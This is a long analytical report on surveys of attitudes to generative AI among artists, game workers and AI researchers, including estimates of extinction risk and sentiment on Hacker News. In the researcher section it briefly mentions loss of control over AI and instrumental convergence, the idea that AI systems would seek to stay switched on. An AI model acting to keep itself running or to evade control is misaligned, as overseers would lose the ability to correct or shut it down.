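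Older British figures point the same way, with the same weakness. The Society of Authors found that 26% of illustrators had lost work, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The survey had 787 respondents, as reported in The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*, and they included novelists, translators and journalists as well as illustrators. The figures of 26%, 32% and 46% come from surveys by two organisations with different members, so they are weak evidence of a steady trend.

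Photographers report still heavier losses. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). About 600 of the association's roughly 3,000 members responded, so the share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the others had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. The true share is surely between these extremes, but the survey doesn't show where. Respondents also reported a 10% rise in income over the year, so average income can rise even while photographers lose commissions to AI.

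More than half of the respondents to the Association of Illustrators' survey said their income from illustration had fallen in the past 12 months. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could say how much money they had lost, over half had lost at least £2,500 in that time, and nearly a quarter had lost at least £10,000. People with large, obvious losses are likely to be the ones who know the amount, so these figures probably overstate the typical loss. The association warned against blaming AI alone, since illustrators also face a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets.

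Illustrators also have trouble knowing why a commission disappeared. Some clients say they used AI instead. Others never get in touch, and the illustrator may mistake a budget cut for a switch to AI, or the reverse.

AI has also changed the commissions that illustrators still get. In the 2026 survey, 62% had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or mood board, 31% had faced pressure to accept lower fees and 27% had been given less time. According to 新京报, 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw an AI image, while Corrêa de Brito writes that they were hired to do so. The two accounts differ slightly, because an illustrator can turn down a request. In the United States, an artist recalled a client asking her to recreate an AI reference image in her own style, according to Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026). Such work is a form of craft displacement,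 because the illustrator keeps the fee but loses much of the invention.

The largest survey, by the Freelance League of Japan, collected answers from 24,991 people in creative work, according to Amber V in *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*. Illustrators made up 54% of respondents and manga artists 15%. Of all respondents, 88.6% agreed that generative AI was a serious threat to their livelihood, 65.3% of them strongly, and 93.3% worried about losing present or future work. About 12% said AI had already reduced their earnings.

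The news report doesn't describe how the League found these people, and even 25,000 answers wouldn't correct a biased sample. The gap between 88.6% and 12% is more informative, because the same people gave both answers. About seven respondents expected to lose income for every one who already had, so artists in Japan feel threatened mostly because of what they expect or see happening to others.

These surveys agree most closely on consent and disclosure. In Britain, 98% of the illustrators wanted AI companies to get permission before training on copyrighted images. In Japan, 92.8% wanted a legal duty to list the copyrighted works in the training data, 61.6% wanted companies to ask first, and another 26.6% wanted training banned in principle. When the League asked about ways of sharing revenue, the most common answer, given by a third, was that none of the options was acceptable, because these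 artists don't see payment as a substitute for control. Many of Lovato's respondents took a milder view. Their most popular answer on fair compensation, chosen by 23%, was that they didn't need to profit themselves but didn't want for-profit companies to profit either.

Lovato and colleagues found that illustrators were less likely than others to want disclosure, which contradicts the British figure. The difference was statistically significant, but the sample included only nine illustrators, so a couple of unusual answers would be enough to produce it.

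### How surveys of artists can give both 62% and 99%

The 62% from 2023 and the 99% from 2025–26 come from different questions. Lovato and colleagues asked whether AI threatened art workers, while Jiang and colleagues asked whether respondents liked it. In the second survey, the closest equivalent to the threat question is the 80% who felt they were competing with AI, which is not far from 62%.

In the older survey, the closest equivalent to the 99% is the 28% who disagreed that AI art was a positive development, so comparing these figures makes the gap between the two surveys larger. Wording may still explain a good part of the gap. Someone who dislikes AI art but thinks the field will survive it could choose "neutral", and 27% chose that answer. Together, the two answers account for 55% of Lovato's respondents, so at most 55% can have had a low opinion of AI, unless some people who dislike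 AI also called AI art a positive development.

A neutral option also affects threat figures. In 2023, 18% of respondents chose it on the threat question. Excluding them raises the share who saw a threat to three-quarters, much closer to the later surveys, with no change in opinion.

Headlines can differ even more from the survey question. The DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers 81 percent say AI dulls creativity* (2026), a press release from a research centre at the University of Exeter, reports that 78% of British creative professionals believe AI is making creative work feel "soulless". According to Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity*, those 78% agreed that AI work "often feels homogenised and less likely to connect with audiences". That statement combines two claims and does not include the word "soulless".

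Recruitment probably accounts for most of the difference that wording can't explain. About half of Lovato's respondents had made art with AI, while 85% of Jiang's never used it at work. If 85% of Lovato's sample had been non-users who answered as its actual non-users did, the share seeing a threat would have risen only from about 63% to 67%, and the share calling AI art positive would have fallen from 46% to 33%. The larger share of non-users explains part of the difference, but the non-users in the later survey were also far more hostile than those in the earlier one. Restricting the survey to professionals can't explain their greater hostility, since Lovato's professionals were no more hostile than the amateurs.

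The way the invitation spread is a better explanation. Members of a survey panel answer questionnaires on all sorts of subjects, so they don't need a strong view on AI to take part. Jiang's respondents mostly heard of the survey from other artists, in communities where using AI can damage a person's reputation. The sample was also narrow in other ways. Two-thirds of respondents identified as LGBTQ+, compared with 28% in the 2026 game industry survey. This shows that the link circulated within particular circles, and artists who use AI may not belong to them. It doesn't mean that sexuality or gender determines views on AI. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that an invitation to describe AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with strong complaints.

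Selection bias would have to be extreme to produce this result alone. If 80% of all professional artists dislike generative AI, those who do would have to be about 25 times as likely to answer as the rest for the survey to find 99%. A gap that large is unlikely if people decide separately whether to respond, but it could arise if friends pass the link to each other, because the link might never reach the other 20%. Even so, it would be strange if most professional artists liked generative AI and this survey had missed nearly all of them.

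The surveys were also taken at different times. Lovato and colleagues explained AI art to respondents with a picture of a cat in the style of Van Gogh, made by DALL-E mini, an early and rather crude generator. By late 2025, artists saw AI images at work every day and some had lost clients. No published survey has put the same question to the same kind of artists in both years, so we don't know how much of the percentage-point difference is due to timing. The rising losses among British illustrators suggest that some of it is.

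Two other surveys show how much results can depend on who is asked. The DIGIT Lab found that 94% of British creative professionals used AI in some part of their process, and over four in ten used it daily. Its respondents included writers and journalists as well as designers, and "some part" could mean writing an email. Still, 81% of the designers said that AI dulls creativity, so heavy use and a low opinion of AI coexisted in that group.

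Adobe, which sells image software with AI built in, reported much more favorable views of AI in *How Creatives Are Thinking About AI* (2026). It placed 41% of respondents in a "pragmatic middle" that is open to AI but unconvinced, and 86% of that group say that AI has been positive for their work overall. Differences in who responds may explain part of the gap, since illustrators who have deleted Adobe's programs in protest are unlikely to answer its questionnaire and quite likely to answer one from Jiang and colleagues.

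The 99% figure is best read as the view of professional artists in online communities that reject AI, and it is probably close to the truth for them. It must be too high for the whole group of people who earn money from images. The 62% figure comes from a broader group, but it is three years old and that group included hardly any illustrators, so it is a poor guide to what illustrators think now.

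### Game workers since 2024

GDC's survey avoids several of these problems because people across a whole industry answer the same question. For *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), published in January, the organisers surveyed more than 2,300 people, of whom 22% worked in game design and writing, 17% in programming and 16% in visual and technical arts. The report gives three years of answers about generative AI's impact on the industry.

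| Answer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |
| Positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |

In 2024, slightly more answers were positive than negative. By 2026, there were about seven negative answers for each positive one. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who called the impact mixed fell from 51% to 30%, nearly as much as the negative share rose. On balance, most of the shift therefore came from the middle of the scale, and few of the new critics can have been positive the year before.

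GDC warns that "changes to the 2026 survey make year-on-year comparisons difficult" and says that reliable ones will have to wait until 2027. It makes an exception for AI, and its announcement of the results includes the heading "Opinions on Generative AI Hit a New Low" (GDC, 2026).

The organisers widened the survey beyond developers to include more investors, marketers, support staff and educators, and gave each group its own questions. They also tried harder to reach people outside the United States, whose share of the sample rose from 42% to 46%.

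The wider sample probably hid part of the rise in negative views, because business staff are more positive about AI than the people who make games, and adding more of them should have lowered the negative share. The three largest crafts made up 55% of the 2026 sample and were about 62% negative between them, so everyone else must have been about 40% negative for the total to be 52%. No mix of these two groups with their 2026 opinions would average 30% negative, the 2025 figure, so a change in the mix can't explain the rise. The real increase among game makers may have been larger than 22 points.

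The other changes are harder to judge. If GDC altered the answer options, some people who would have chosen "mixed" may have moved to "negative", just as developers' trust seemed to jump when Stack Overflow replaced its scale. A change in who responded could also have moved the figure. For that to explain the whole rise from 30% to 52%, people with a negative view would have to have become two and a half times as likely to respond, relative to everyone else, as they were the year before. That is possible when organisers seek new respondents, but not very likely.

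The earlier rise, from 18% to 30%, came before the 2026 redesign, so opinion was already getting worse. The 2026 figure is good evidence that it continued to worsen, but weak evidence that it did so faster.

Layoffs may have added to the negative views of AI in the game industry. Of the respondents to the 2026 survey, 17% had been laid off in the previous 12 months and another 11% in the year before that. Only about 6% of those affected by layoffs said their company had given automation or AI as a reason, compared with 43% for restructuring. Game workers listed AI adoption as one of several causes, along with mismanagement and greed. A worker who sees executives cut staff while spending on AI may well call AI bad for the industry, even if AI replaced nobody.

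### Artists, programmers and managers on one question

Artists and programmers seem to have opposite opinions of AI when separate surveys are compared. Jiang found that 99% of artists disliked generative AI, while only about 22% of Stack Overflow's respondents were unfavourable to AI tools in their work. In the game industry, where both groups answered the same question in the same weeks, 64% of artists and 59% of programmers called AI's impact negative, as did 63% of designers and writers. With fewer than 400 people in each group, the five-point gap between artists and programmers could easily be due to chance, even in a random sample.

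Some of that agreement must come from the question, which is about the whole industry rather than a programmer's own tools. Game programmers may also differ from other programmers, since they work among artists and have been through the same layoffs. Still, the agreement suggests that the large gap between programmers and artists in other surveys comes partly from asking programmers about tools they use and artists about something that competes with them.

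The clearer divide in games is between the people who make them and the people who run the business. Among executives, 19% called AI's impact positive, compared with 7% of all respondents, and executives were also more likely to call it mixed. The share was also 19% among business operations staff, but that group was so small that the figure may be based on about ten people.

Use of generative AI also rises with seniority. In 2026, 47% of upper management used it in their jobs, compared with 36% of studio directors and 29% of the staff below them. Among business professionals the figure was 58%, compared with 30% among everyone working at a game studio. This fits an art director's remark in Jiang's survey that "only the CEO and staff immediately beneath him" seemed to like AI.

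The tasks explain much of this, because managers mostly know AI as a help with routine work, while artists know it as a way to generate pictures. Among those who used AI, 81% used it for research or brainstorming, 47% for things like email and scheduling, which take up much of a manager's day, and 47% for help with code. Only 19%, or about 7% of all respondents, used it to generate assets, the pictures, models and sounds that go into a game.

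GDC suggests that people in the game industry like generative AI less the more they know about it. The three-year trend could support this, but the job groups that use AI most also have the highest opinion of it. As with developers' trust, neither pattern shows whether use changes opinion or opinion changes use.

The survey also asked 50 students and just over 100 educators. 57% of the students called AI's impact negative, while 53% of the educators called it mixed. Educators were also more likely to use AI (58% vs. 39%). The student sample is small, so this is only weak evidence, but it matches the pattern among workers, in which the people with the least power over their future are the most hostile to AI.

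Of the respondents, 36% used generative AI at work and only 7% thought it was good for the industry, so at least four in five users didn't think it was good for the industry. A senior artist in Ukraine called AI theft but expected to be fired for not using it. A solo developer in Washington state couldn't afford to compete without it but refused to put its output into a game.

More than 1,600 people explained how they decide whether to use AI, and about 30% of the answers opposed using it in any capacity. GDC produced that figure by sentiment analysis with its own AI tool, so it is rougher than the figures from the multiple-choice questions. One game designer in California wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." If many others do the same, the 36% is too low. Jiang's survey could be more affected by this, because those artists had identified themselves to the researchers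 and worked in fields where being caught using AI could end a career. Some of the 85% who said they never use AI may have hidden their use to protect themselves.

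## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public. Two large surveys measured their views on the worst outcomes in different ways. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. When AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked for the probability of something very similar, the median answer was 5%. The two results are compatible because a researcher can give existential risk a 5% probability and still worry more about something else.

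### Benefits, risks and the British public

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe the UCL survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They collected the names of everyone who had posted a paper between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, an online repository of research papers, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. About 7,600 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, keeping only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form.

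Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, but the sample also included scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so employees of the companies that build the largest models could have made up only a modest part of the sample.

Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. More of the public gave neither answer, but among people who gave one of them, a third of the public thought the risks were greater, compared with about one in ten researchers. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

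In a Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the American public, according to Communications of the ACM.

Researchers and the public agree much more about harms. Choosing from a list, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. After that, the public worried about worse customer service and researchers about people having less contact with each other. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries, while the public sample came from one country and was surveyed a year earlier. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that UK-based researchers did not differ much from the rest.

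Researchers lean the same way as the artists on training data, though less strongly. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry. The share was 37% among the British public, but a quarter of them answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Excluding those answers, a little under half of both researchers and the public wanted permission. By comparison, 98% of British illustrators want it.

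### The one thing that worries researchers most

The UCL team also asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Open questions don't suggest answers to respondents, but someone has to sort the responses afterwards, and the results depend on how they do it.

The team received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, describes trying automated methods before coding the answers by hand. Each answer could fall into up to three of the 51 final categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%.

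The ranking would look different with broader categories. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so a single category for bad uses of AI would rank far above any other. Fears about very advanced AI are also split into five categories: existential risk (3%), alignment and control (whether AI will pursue human goals and stay under human control, 4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together these cover 12% of answers if none was counted twice, and at least 4% if many were. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Even 12% would be about half the share that mentioned bad uses.

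The subtitle of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because each respondent was asked for only one worry. A researcher who wrote "fake news" may have put extinction second or may think it absurd.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as a potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, though, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly modest in mind. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as a worry (about 5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

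### Putting a number on catastrophe

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of the 2022 survey and the much larger October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded.

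Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts gave each person one of three wordings at random:

- Half were asked about future advances in AI in general, with no time limit. The median was 5%.
- A quarter were asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. The median was 10%.
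- The remaining quarter were asked about the next 100 years only. The median was 5%.

In a question that didn't focus on extinction, everyone also had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, and the mean was 9%.

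A median of 5% means that at least half of respondents answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less. It doesn't mean that researchers agree on 5%. On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad result at 10% or more.

Still, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. UCL found a similar overall mood the following summer.

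### How 3% and 5% can both be true

The UCL figure is a share of people and the AI Impacts figure is a probability, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose 100 researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and a 95% chance of flooding the internet with disinformation. If each names the likelier event as their biggest worry, nobody names extinction, but the median estimate of its probability is 5%. In another group, three people might name extinction while the other 97 think it impossible, which would make the median zero. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the median probability of a risk from how many people name it first.

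AI Impacts also found both patterns within its own sample. In 2023, it asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share choosing "extreme". A researcher can rank deepfakes above extinction and still give extinction a probability that would be unacceptable in air travel.

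A 5% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so someone who believed that number literally and weighed worries by expected harm would surely put extinction first. Perhaps researchers do believe the number but, like most people, worry more about harms that are close and visible. Or they may hold it loosely, as a way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The UCL result is some evidence for one or both explanations, but it doesn't show which is right.

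The AI Impacts question also covers more than extinction. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction and how much on severe disempowerment or something similar. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. "Researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore a misleading summary of the result.

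### The argument about wording

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In their view, AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and the survey format hides researchers' uncertainty and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, focuses on existential risk.

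Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are worth having. The survey answers disprove the claim people used to make that nobody working in AI worried about extinction. Grace also argues that any government decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone rests on a guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are better than unstated ones.

The survey's own results show that these estimates are rough. The median estimate was 5% for the probability that AI causes extinction, but 10% for the probability that losing control of AI does. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the overall one. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from different kinds of people answering. More likely, mentioning loss of control brought a vivid scenario to mind.

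The answers about timing were even more inconsistent. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

Another criticism is that people say "5%" when they mean a tiny chance. Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the prompt asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and included examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it seems unlikely that they all meant a minuscule chance. These are fair points, and Grace notes that researchers who had thought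 a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than the rest. But nobody has tried the "1 in X" format on a large sample of AI researchers, which would be an inexpensive way to check whether they mean something smaller.

### The argument about who answered

Most people invited to either survey did not respond. UCL's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%. AI Impacts got at least one answer from 15% of the people it contacted, and 14% reached the last question.

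Grace criticises the UCL survey for its low response rate, for excluding a fifth of completed questionnaires and for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure bias in who responded. O'Donovan and colleagues also expect some self-selection. AI Impacts did more to address this problem: it paid respondents $50, sent many reminders and described the subject in its 2023 invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

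The remaining worry is that people who fear AI were more eager to take part. Grace's best reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These people are unlikely to have joined the survey out of passion for the topic.

Still, a small response bias could move the median slightly. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. If researchers who hold that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be only half, and the true median could be a little under 5%. At least 64% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance, so for the true median to be zero, such researchers would have to be about 1.8 times as likely to respond as those who gave it none. The safest reading is that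 the typical researcher puts the chance of such outcomes in the low single digits or slightly higher.

UCL's main finding is less sensitive to who responded. Existential risk could be the top worry of 10% of all AI researchers only if those researchers were a third as likely to respond as the rest. It is hard to see why people that worried about AI would be so much less likely to answer a survey about it.

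*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme example of how recruitment can affect survey results. An audience at Harvard University answered a version of the first AI Impacts question, and their median before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but most of the gap surely comes from who chooses to attend an event on the subject.

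### Do researchers worry less because they know less?

If some researchers give AI catastrophe a 0% chance and others 50%, the first group may not have read the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this explanation with 111 people, mostly academics, after emailing about 1,090. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came through the AI safety fellowship that funded the study.

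Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Although 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

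People who knew the AI safety literature tended to worry more. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 that accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term well, so the 15% is around four people.

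Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. Safety researchers are the clearest example. They made up about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, and were far less likely than the rest to call the risks overstated. If they also scored two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, those ten people alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even if reading made no difference to anyone else.

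Field's study also included an experiment, which could in principle show the direction of causation. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from knowing a literature.

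The AI Impacts data provide a larger test of whether researchers are complacent because they don't know the arguments. Those who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability as everyone else, but theirs should have been much lower if ignorance of the arguments made researchers complacent.

### Whether views have moved since 2024

The UCL fieldwork is more than two years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. No published series compares answers to the same questions from the same kind of AI researchers before and after those models arrived. UCL has published only one wave. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace described the results as "coming soon" in late 2025, but they don't appear to have come out.

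Older surveys show that some of these opinions used to change slowly. The 2019 figures in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who invited 2,652 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and got 524 responses. The figures for the other three years come from AI Impacts surveys, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
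| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Think society should prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | – | 68% | 70% |

Researchers became less hopeful about the best outcomes and more supportive of safety research, while their median probability for the worst outcomes hardly changed. The 2% median in 2019 may reflect a real dip or only a different sample. Despite the steady median, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the expected date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, so faster progress doesn't automatically make researchers more pessimistic.

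The closest thing to a current survey series is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, but also economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the first wave, in summer 2025, with the same people's answers in April and May 2026. They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

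A panel avoids the composition effect, but this rise is small and concerns the size of AI's impact, so an expert who has grown more frightened and one who has grown more excited could both have raised their answers.

The institute did ask about approval in 2026, when 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. This is nearly identical to Pew's 56%, but the match may be a coincidence, so it may not show that expert opinion has held steady. The public's answers were much further apart, with 42% positive in the institute's survey and 17% in Pew's. Americans are very unlikely to have warmed to AI that quickly, so the two surveys must differ in wording or in whom they reached.

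Experts can be more hopeful than the public about AI and also think a serious accident is more likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% for the public. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI Impacts' 5% falls between the two, but the surveys asked different experts about different events under different conditions, so this doesn't show that views have stayed the same.

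Other recent figures come from even less comparable groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the judgements of 272 experts, 99% of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to control the pace of AI development, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, but they are not a sample because only people who agreed with the statement signed it.

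The strongest hint of a shift is a survey that Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 39% chose a faster one. The questions differ, since someone can prefer a slower pace without wanting anyone to impose it, and the samples may differ too. A rise from about a third to more than half would fit with growing worry among researchers, but confirming it will require repeating one of the older surveys.

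## What forum posts show

Surveys only reach people who agree to answer them, but programmers and artists also write about AI unprompted on Hacker News, a forum popular in the software industry, and on Reddit. On Hacker News, the share of popular AI posts labelled negative rose from 27% to 42% during 2025. On Reddit, trust in generative AI stayed slightly ahead of distrust from late 2022 to mid-2025. These are shares of posts, not people, and a computer program decided which posts counted as negative.

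### From posts to a trend line

Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*, collected two years of Hacker News stories, 24,650 in total, that linked to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Next, they kept only titles with AI-related words such as "llm", "chatbot" or "claude", which left 2,195 stories. The program looked for whole words, so "BRAIN" didn't count as a mention of AI. The team left out "palm" and "transformer", which are AI terms but also have ordinary meanings. The count depends heavily on the choice of words. *How much of Hacker News is AI?* (beekthos, 2026) reports that 14.4% of this year's new Hacker News titles contain the word "AI", but 21.9% match a wider list that includes model and company names.

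A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, then does the sentiment analysis. Researchers now often use a large language model for this.

The fourth step is to check the labels against human readers. Two members of the team independently labeled 385 stories and 385 comments. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72 for stories and 0.63 for comments, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion and tested four models against the agreed labels. The best, GPT-4o mini, had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines how often a label is correct with how many of the true cases the model finds. An older model, BERT, scored only 0.60 on comments.

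Finally, the researchers add up the labels by month or quarter. Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues found that most reactions were neutral and that more were positive than negative. That result is unsurprising, since at least 19% of the AI developers in their sample were promoting their own projects.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 85 papers that recommend language models for labelling, and more than half ignored validation against human labels. The team then repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and various prompts. Even with the best models, about 31% of the hypotheses they tested led to a wrong conclusion. Current models are better, but a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk of a wrong conclusion. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%.

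### Hacker News in 2025

The best-known analysis is Zach Perkel's *When did AI take over Hacker News?*, published on Perkel's site in August 2025. Perkel, who works at the AI company Fractal, collected the 24,910 posts that reached the Hacker News top ten between 1 January 2019 and 15 August 2025. According to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025), 27% of the posts about AI were negative in the first quarter of 2025, 36% in the second and 42% in the third. The last two figures were the two highest since ChatGPT's release. FAUN.dev's *When Did AI Take Over Hacker News?* reports that 52% of AI posts over the whole period were positive, and that GPT-5-mini classified the posts.

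The number of AI posts also rose, from 39 in the first quarter of 2019 to 337 in the third quarter of 2025, which was only half over. The last figure looks odd because the sample averages about ten posts a day, or some 470 in the 46 days from 1 July, so 337 would put AI at about 70% of the top ten. Readers discussing the analysis on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, estimated AI's share of the front page at anywhere from a fifth to at least half, but the highest count any of them reported was 13 stories on a page of 30. If 337 is a projection for the full quarter, AI's share is about 36%, which is more plausible.

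The rise in the share of negative posts from 27% to 42% is probably too large to be chance, though the step from 36% to 42% could come from which articles happened to reach the top. This assumes samples of about the size that Gizmodo's figures imply for the second quarter of 2025, at least 250 or so AI posts. It is harder to know whether the rise was the start of a lasting trend. The 42% figure covers six weeks that included OpenAI's release of GPT-5 on 7 August, so reactions to that one product may have strongly affected it.

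Quarterly counts also can't date a change precisely. FAUN.dev writes that talk about AI took off after the release of GPT-4, rather than ChatGPT. But Gizmodo reports that the big jump, from 89 posts to 174, came between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023. ChatGPT came out a month before that first quarter began and GPT-4 about two weeks before it ended, so if anything the jump fits ChatGPT better. Weekly counts would show which release the rise followed.

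People also disagree about what counts as "negative". One essay that had topped the site was about whether readers wanted the future that AI's promoters describe as inevitable. Perkel described it as "pretty negative", but in a Hacker News thread about the analysis, several readers called the essay fair, and one complained that any polite question now counts as negativity. Another thought criticism was negative by definition. If people can't agree on how to label such an essay, the classifier has no single correct label to match.

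Perkel doesn't appear to have extended the series into 2026. The closest follow-up is *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN*, an April Fools' project by another Hacker News user, easygenes (2026). An AI model made over 300,000 judgements of top posts and their top comments going back to 2010, scoring each for "disgruntled" pessimism about AI. By this measure, pessimism reached a record in spring 2026 and had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release.

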